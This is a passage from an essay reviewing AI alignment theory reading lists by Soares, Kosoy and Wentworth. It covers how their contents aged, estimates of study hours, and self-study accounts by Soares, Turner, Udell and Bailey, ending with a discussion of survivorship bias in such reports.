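Kosoy's list is younger than Soares's guide, and she still uses it for teaching, so she has more reason to keep it current. In 2023 she recommended the infra-Bayesianism sequence and infra-Bayesian physicalism in the part on her own agenda. By April 2026 the headings in this part of the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* were "Robust/infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning" and "Formal Computational Realism", her newer name for physicalism. The general textbooks, including the four works she recommended in 2021, have changed less.

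The authors of the infra-Bayesianism sequence still stand by the research, although they now send newcomers to Gelb's introduction of 2025. They had to explain, for example, how an agent should update its beliefs when it plans for the worst case. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and cannot say how likely either is:

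- In the first, it gets 1 if it names the side that is showing and 0 if it does not.
- In the second, it gets ½ whenever the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

If the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails". Before the toss, it also has to plan what to say if it sees heads. If it plans to say "heads", it can expect 1 in the first environment but only ¼ in the second. If it plans to say "tails", it can expect ½ in the first and ¾ in the second. Always saying "tails" is the better plan because the agent can then expect at least ½ in either environment.

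Now suppose the coin shows heads and the agent thinks again. Either answer gets 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". It can stick to its plan only if it remembers what it stood to gain from the other side of the coin, which was ½ in the first environment and ¼ in the second. The sequence introduced a mathematical object, the sa-measure, to store this information. Agents of this kind still need the information, whatever notation researchers use.

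Many people have tried to explain the theory more clearly. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* lists seven further introductions from 2021 to 2023, including a video series for beginners. In March 2023 Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. A student who started with the original sequence in 2020 would have learned the same central ideas, but in notation that its authors have since abandoned.

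### What has taken the guide's place

Soares's guide was still on MIRI's website in April 2026, with the notice of June 2022 at the top. People still cite it. Longterm Wiki's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence* calls it useful for understanding agent foundations, and five other pages of the wiki refer to it. The wiki also credits it with covering mesa-optimization, in which a trained system develops goals that differ from those its developers trained it for. The guide does not discuss this subject, which researchers named only in 2019.

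MIRI now works mainly on other things. In May 2025, one of the newest entries on the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page was MIRI's research agenda on how governments could prevent AI from causing human extinction. Longterm Wiki's copy of MIRI's publications page includes a 2025 paper on how much computing power researchers need to discover better AI algorithms. Provability logic is of little use for work on these questions.

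No single list has replaced the guide. *Self-study*, a 2026 directory of AI safety courses and reading lists, has 24 entries, most of them about AI safety in general, engineering or policy. The only two about the theory in this field are Kosoy's list and a guide to agent foundations by Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that builds resources for people entering the field. That guide is for readers who think that aligning superintelligent systems will require precise proposals based on a strong theory. The directory doesn't include Soares's guide or Wentworth's.

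The Iliad materials are the best replacement for someone who wants exercises and lecture notes on current research, but they assume most of the mathematics that Soares's basic books teach. A student without that background would also need textbooks from one of the older lists.

### Which parts have aged

Textbooks have lasted best. MIRI replaced only two after mid-2015, each with a book on much the same subject. No new discovery had made the old books wrong. Most of the courses that disappeared after 2013 depended on a forecast of how people would build AI.

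The research problems have also lasted well, even where MIRI stopped working on them. Seven years after Soares listed naturalized induction as a problem, Kosoy and Appel proposed a formal theory of it in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). Their agent considers hypotheses about the physical world and the results of computations. From each hypothesis, it works out which computations the universe is running, and so where in the universe its own program might be. The hypotheses can describe physics in different terms, which is relevant to de Blanc's problem of agents whose theories change.

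The theory has an awkward consequence called the monotonicity principle, which says that the agent can never regard a world as worse because the universe runs an additional computation. If experiences are computations, the agent could not prefer that a painful experience had never happened. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. The theory was still her best guess about naturalized induction. Marcus Ogren published a version of it without the principle in April 2025.

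Newcomb's problem has similarly outlasted several of the theories Soares listed for it. Diffractor and Vanessa handle it with two environments, one where the predictor expects the agent to take one box and one where it expects the agent to take both. They add a rule that the agent gets an infinite reward if it does something the predictor did not expect. An agent that plans for the worst case can then ignore any environment where the prediction is wrong. The worst it can get is $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one. Researchers have since programmed a small infra-Bayesian agent that makes the best choice in this problem.

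Papers have aged fastest, particularly surveys and first attempts at a solution. Soares had demoted MIRI's first paper on tiling agents to an "older, choppier introduction" within a few years. Papers with a complete theorem have lasted longer. The 2014 proof that two FairBots cooperate remains valid, and researchers still cite it.

Some of the problems may have lasted only because few people worked on them. Kosoy wrote in her review that she had spent most of the previous year on bandits and made little progress on the open problems in physicalism. Students can still rely on the basic books Soares recommended and on his descriptions of the problems, but they should look for papers published after 2015 before trying to solve a problem.

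## What readers who followed the lists report

Of the three main lists, Kosoy's assumes the most schooling and Wentworth's the least. Soares's basic subjects require some calculus and a little linear algebra. Wentworth begins with high-school programming and physics, though he wrote his *Study Guide* for students who aren't already struggling with a normal course load.

Readers who can't yet write proofs have the hardest time. In *Working Review*, a former student recalls changing linear algebra classes largely because of the textbook, Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*. The student had done a lot of calculation with matrices but had not learned to prove things, and the book had too few worked examples. Another person, who had studied from Axler at an ordinary state university, commented under Soares's *Book review linear algebra done right MIRI course list* that the book was good for the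 best students on the course, and thought the rest wouldn't have read any textbook.

The books cost little, since several are free online, but a student who gives up paid work to read them may lose a large part of a year's income. The lists don't come with a teacher, and Soares took his questions to a public website, Mathematics Stack Exchange. *Linear algebra self-study* describes reading Axler with a Brown University syllabus for the reading schedule and homework, then a Berkeley syllabus for further chapters. The course took three months, about as long as it takes Brown's students.

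### Hours of reading

A rough estimate of Soares's reading rate is three pages of mathematics an hour, including time for exercises. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014), he estimated that he had spent slightly less than 500 hours on seven textbooks, some research papers and his own written reviews. He read about 1,000 pages of mathematics, from three whole books and half of two others, and about 1,350 pages of psychology, from two books. If he read the psychology at 30 pages an hour and spent a quarter of the remaining time on papers and reviews, he had about 340 hours for mathematics.

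The table gives approximate page counts for the MIRI basics and for the chapters Kosoy names.

| MIRI basics | Pages | Kosoy's named chapters | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halmos | 100 | Goldreich, 1, 2, 5, 10 | 190 |
| Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey, 1–18 | 240 | Comon and co-authors, 1 | 30 |
| Jaynes, 1–4 | 115 | Kreyszig, 1–4 | 300 |
| Pearl, 1–5 | 290 | Durrett, 4–6 | 120 |
| Wasserman | 420 | Cover and Thomas, 2 | 45 |
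| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | 400 | Mac Lane, I, III, IV, VI | 100 |
| Russell and Norvig | 1,000 | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, Part I, 21 | 100 |
| | | Kearns and Vazirani, 8 | 35 |
| | | Lattimore and Szepesvári, II, III, V, VIII | 240 |
| | | Russell and Norvig, 17 | 35 |
| **Total** | **2,565** | **Total** | **1,195** |

Russell and Norvig's book is easier to read, so a reader might manage ten pages an hour. The MIRI basics would then take about 620 hours (1,565/3 + 1,000/10), not counting Ng's course or any of the papers on research problems. Someone who studies 20 hours a week would need about 31 weeks.

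The chapters Kosoy names would take about 400 hours to read at three pages an hour. That estimate is probably too low, because the books are advanced and the chapters often rely on earlier ones. It also omits her research papers and the books for which she names no chapters. Axler warns students that they are probably going too fast if they spend less than an hour on a page. At a page an hour, the same chapters would take about 1,200 hours, or 60 weeks at 20 hours a week.

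The materials in Wentworth's guide are too varied to measure the workload in pages. A one-semester course at an American college takes roughly 135 hours, so forty subjects, at one course each, would take about 5,400 hours. That is close to 1,000 hours a year over the five or six years he said he needed.

### Soares's eighteen weeks

Soares studied from 11 August to 12 December 2013 while working as a programmer at Google. On a normal weekday he studied for an hour and a half before work, half an hour at lunch and three or four hours in the evening. He read *Heuristics and Biases*, *Cognitive Science*, *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists*, Halmos, half of *Model Theory*, *Computability and Logic*, and half of *The Logic of Provability*. When he got stuck on an exercise, he put it aside, and if he was still stuck later, he rewrote the problem in his own words. If that didn't solve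 it, he at least knew what to ask. He skipped exercises that he found tedious and already understood.

In December he attended a MIRI workshop on logic, probability and reflection. MIRI had invited him for two days and said he could stay longer if things went well. There he helped Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, find a result about tiling agents that became known as Fallenstein's Monster. MIRI made him a research associate within weeks and a full-time research fellow about a month later. Fourteen months after that he became its executive director.

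Soares's case is the strongest documented support for studying first, but he had covered only a small part of the 2013 course list when he made his contribution. He later judged that neither psychology book was particularly relevant to MIRI's research. He spent the last few weeks before the workshop on specific topics and papers, which is close to learning on demand. He read Axler only afterwards. Until then he knew linear algebra mostly from part of a discrete mathematics course, where he said he had been "memorizing passwords". He recommended that readers with a similar background start with just three books: Halmos, *Computability and Logic*, and the first two chapters of *Model Theory*.

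Soares's background was unusually good. He had degrees in computer science and economics, had won regional mathematics competitions at school, and had taken a university course in real analysis. He had also started donating to MIRI, and he said that showing his ability and drive to the right people contributed to his success. The field was small then, and a newcomer today would have many more papers to read after the textbooks before reaching an open problem.

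The pace also affected his work and health. His performance at Google fell from "exemplary" to "good", he lost a little weight, and he twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep. He still went camping and saw friends. He planned to slow down, but he thought that someone willing to live with the strain could keep up the pace for much longer.

### Turner's change of mind about textbooks

Alex Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, was a graduate student in 2018 when he began the series *Becoming Stronger*, which he called his journey through the MIRI research guide. He started with Halmos, followed by Russell and Norvig, Axler, and Wasserman. He then read both volumes of Terence Tao's *Analysis*, with a textbook on reinforcement learning in between, and then *Computability and Logic*. The series covers 15 books, including Euclid's *Elements* and a manga guide to physiology.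 Only about six of them are in Soares's guide, and the series does not cover Jaynes.

Turner read about a textbook a month at first. He later lost interest in reading, which he initially blamed on injuring his wrists and becoming somewhat depressed. In *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* (2021), he wrote that he had instead lost interest because he was forgetting nearly everything. He estimated that he had forgotten 95% of the content, despite doing dozens of exercises. In early 2020, an interviewer asked him for an integral that he could have found by a standard high-school method, and he was stumped, although he had reviewed calculus the previous spring.

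The textbooks taught Turner to read mathematics fairly quickly and write proofs, but the definitions and theorems faded unless he had a use for them. He still knew real analysis, which he used regularly in his research. This is good evidence that learning on demand works better for facts than for skills.

His main remedy was Anki, a flashcard program that uses spaced repetition. A card that the user answers correctly might come back after three days, then after eight, then after twenty. Old cards therefore take up less and less time, and the user can add new ones every day without the daily workload growing. Turner advised people to write cards about key ideas and small worked examples, and not to memorise whole proofs. One user reported averaging 19 minutes a day on 362 days of a year, which comes to about 115 hours. Another had tried several times to form the habit and failed each time,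 but endorsed the rest of Turner's advice:

- Study several subjects at once, so that each idea has time to settle before the next one builds on it.
- Do not finish whole textbooks. Learn the most useful 20–40% and move on, since a crucial concept will turn up again elsewhere.
- Choose easier books. Someone who knows from a simple physics book why logs float can later learn the equations of fluid mechanics without also having to work out what they describe.
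- Accept approximate models. Turner once gave up on a high-school chemistry book at chapter two because he knew that its picture of the atom was not quite right.

Turner used to finish every book, partly because it looked better on a CV. By 2021 he had stopped doing that, but he was again reading textbooks for about an hour a day. He thought he might have gained twice as much from his earlier study if he had used his new methods then.

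After finishing his doctorate in 2022, he was more critical. He felt he had treated subjects like analysis and topology as requirements he had to complete before he could be the equal of better-known researchers. A list of prerequisites had given him an obvious next step, which the alignment problem as a whole did not. He also thought he had stayed too long with problems that let him prove theorems. By April 2025 his Alignment Forum profile, *Alex Turner*, described him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. It lists a series on why agents seek power and another on how a maze-solving network works.

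Turner was in a doctoral programme while he read, so nobody can say how much the guide contributed to his success. His regrets are more informative than his success, because he had little reason to exaggerate them.

### Readers who mixed several lists

Later readers tended to pick from several lists. Udell (2022), in *Math Upskilling Notes*, drew on the MIRI research guide, Wentworth's plan and Muehlhauser's textbook thread, and named Soares and Turner among his inspirations. He wrote up three books, by Halmos, Axler and Jaynes. The first two are introductory, so his notes record the early stages of study rather than research that came out of it.

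Posting notes gave him some of the benefits of a teacher, since readers could catch mistakes that someone studying alone could easily miss. In *Linear Algebra Done Right, Axler* (2023), he had written that the eigenvectors of a certain kind of matrix are the entries on its diagonal, and a reader pointed out that he meant the eigenvalues. In the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), for example, the diagonal entries 2 and 3 are the eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches its eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), respectively.

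*A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research* (2022) is by someone who had a six-month grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays for work on large-scale risks. The writer picked whatever sounded interesting from Soares's and Wentworth's lists, reasoning that curiosity roughly tracks how valuable the information is and makes a textbook less tiring. People who aren't curious about anything in particular could list what they might read, note honestly how they feel about each item, and then choose.

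The writer also suggested changes to the lists. The type theory book on Soares's list, by Hindley, is mostly about the lambda calculus and rather hard to read, so the writer suggested *Homotopy Type Theory* instead. The writer had not found topology motivating enough on its own, and was helped by a book that teaches it together with category theory. The writer still wanted people to read Jaynes, but also to learn Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms, under which probabilities are never negative, the whole space of possibilities has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up.

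The writer found the articles on Arbital more effective than anything else for understanding why alignment is difficult. The writer also recommends reading a few research results early to see what kind of mathematics they require. The post is mainly advice and does not include any account of research that followed from the six months.

One reader came back to Wentworth's *Study Guide* after four years and realised that it described what they had studied in the meantime. They had enjoyed it and found the tools very useful for modelling the world. Their only addition was category theory. They said it remained to be seen whether any of it would help improve the world. Another commenter praised an interactive logic textbook for giving them "a very thorough foundation", but found that description funny two years later. Both accounts suggest that people can judge how much they enjoyed a course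 of study long before they can judge how valuable it was.

### Bailey's grant

Jay Bailey's experience fits the case for learning on demand better. He had a computer science degree that included little mathematics, and had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, he says the Long-Term Future Fund paid him 75% of his salary as a contractor, plus money for tutors and computing. He planned to do 25 hours of concentrated work a week but managed about 20 hours a week, counting all his work. That is roughly 440 hours over five months, less than the estimate for the MIRI basics alone, and he spent much of it on machine learning.

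He said he knew introductory linear algebra and some basic probability well but calculus poorly, and that he had read the first few chapters of Jaynes mainly for the concepts. He scored 20 out of 25 on a mathematics contest for American schoolchildren.

Bailey had expected to need a full course in linear algebra before using PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. People at the laboratories where he hoped to work, and an organisation that advised him, helped him cut such prerequisites from his plan, and he studied mathematics alongside programming. He switched to language models when he saw the field moving towards them, and he believes this got him into MATS.

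At that stage Bailey still wanted to learn more mathematics. Wentworth had told a MATS workshop, "If you haven't solved alignment yet, you don't know enough linear algebra." Bailey took this seriously and planned to work through Axler's linear algebra textbook, though a commenter replied that they had read it and hadn't solved alignment yet.

A year later, in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey called the time he spent on mathematics during MATS counterproductive. He wrote that, as an engineer, he would never catch up with people who had mathematics degrees and had competed in the International Olympiad. He had learned from Axler's book what a basis really is, which helped when he studied the inside of neural networks, but the book was far more rigorous than he needed. He gave up partway through a two-week research trial in that field, then found he was more useful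 doing engineering tasks for a better researcher.

The UK government's AI taskforce eventually hired Jay Bailey to work on testing AI models, and his MATS page now lists him at Arcadia Impact. His experience is a good reason for an engineer not to start with a long mathematics list. It is little evidence about alignment theory, which he decided was not one of his strengths.

### What these accounts can show

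People who do well are more likely to write about it. Suppose 100 people start a list and 10 of them become researchers. If 5 of those 10 post an account, and 5 of the other 90 do too, half of the accounts are success stories, although only a tenth of the readers succeeded. The accounts also leave out similar people who never used a list, so we can't tell whether the 10 would have succeeded anyway.

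A commenter on Bailey's second post made the point about survivorship bias, and Bailey said it was the main reason he had written about his mistakes. He added that readers mostly see the field's most impressive work and so get a skewed idea of what a typical researcher produces. He had also decided beforehand to leave the field if he couldn't get a job in it and failed twice to get funding.

Soares's eighteen weeks show that a newcomer did not always need years of reading before contributing to a theorem. Turner's failed interview shows that someone can work carefully through many textbooks and still forget most of the content. But these two cases can't establish how common either outcome is.

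The accounts also provide little evidence about Kosoy's approach, including whether a person can learn to prove theorems in her agenda from the books alone. She published her list in November 2023, after Soares, Turner, Udell and Bailey had done the studying described here.

AI tutors may make the older accounts a poor guide to how long study takes now. A commenter on the *Study Guide* with a background in philosophy and neuroscience hoped to use language models to learn how such models work, but worried that a model would make things up and a beginner wouldn't notice. More accurate models reduce this risk, but students still need to practise. Turner, for example, had trouble remembering what he had already understood, which a clearer explanation would not have solved.

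Soares advised people who take on a plan like his to announce it publicly, because this makes it harder to give up. Public announcements would also help count the people who start. One commenter on the *Study Guide*, for example, was about to leave a job to study full time and asked how long Wentworth's subjects would take. If the lists' writers asked such people to sign up at the start and contacted them a few years later, they would learn much more than they can from the people who choose to post.
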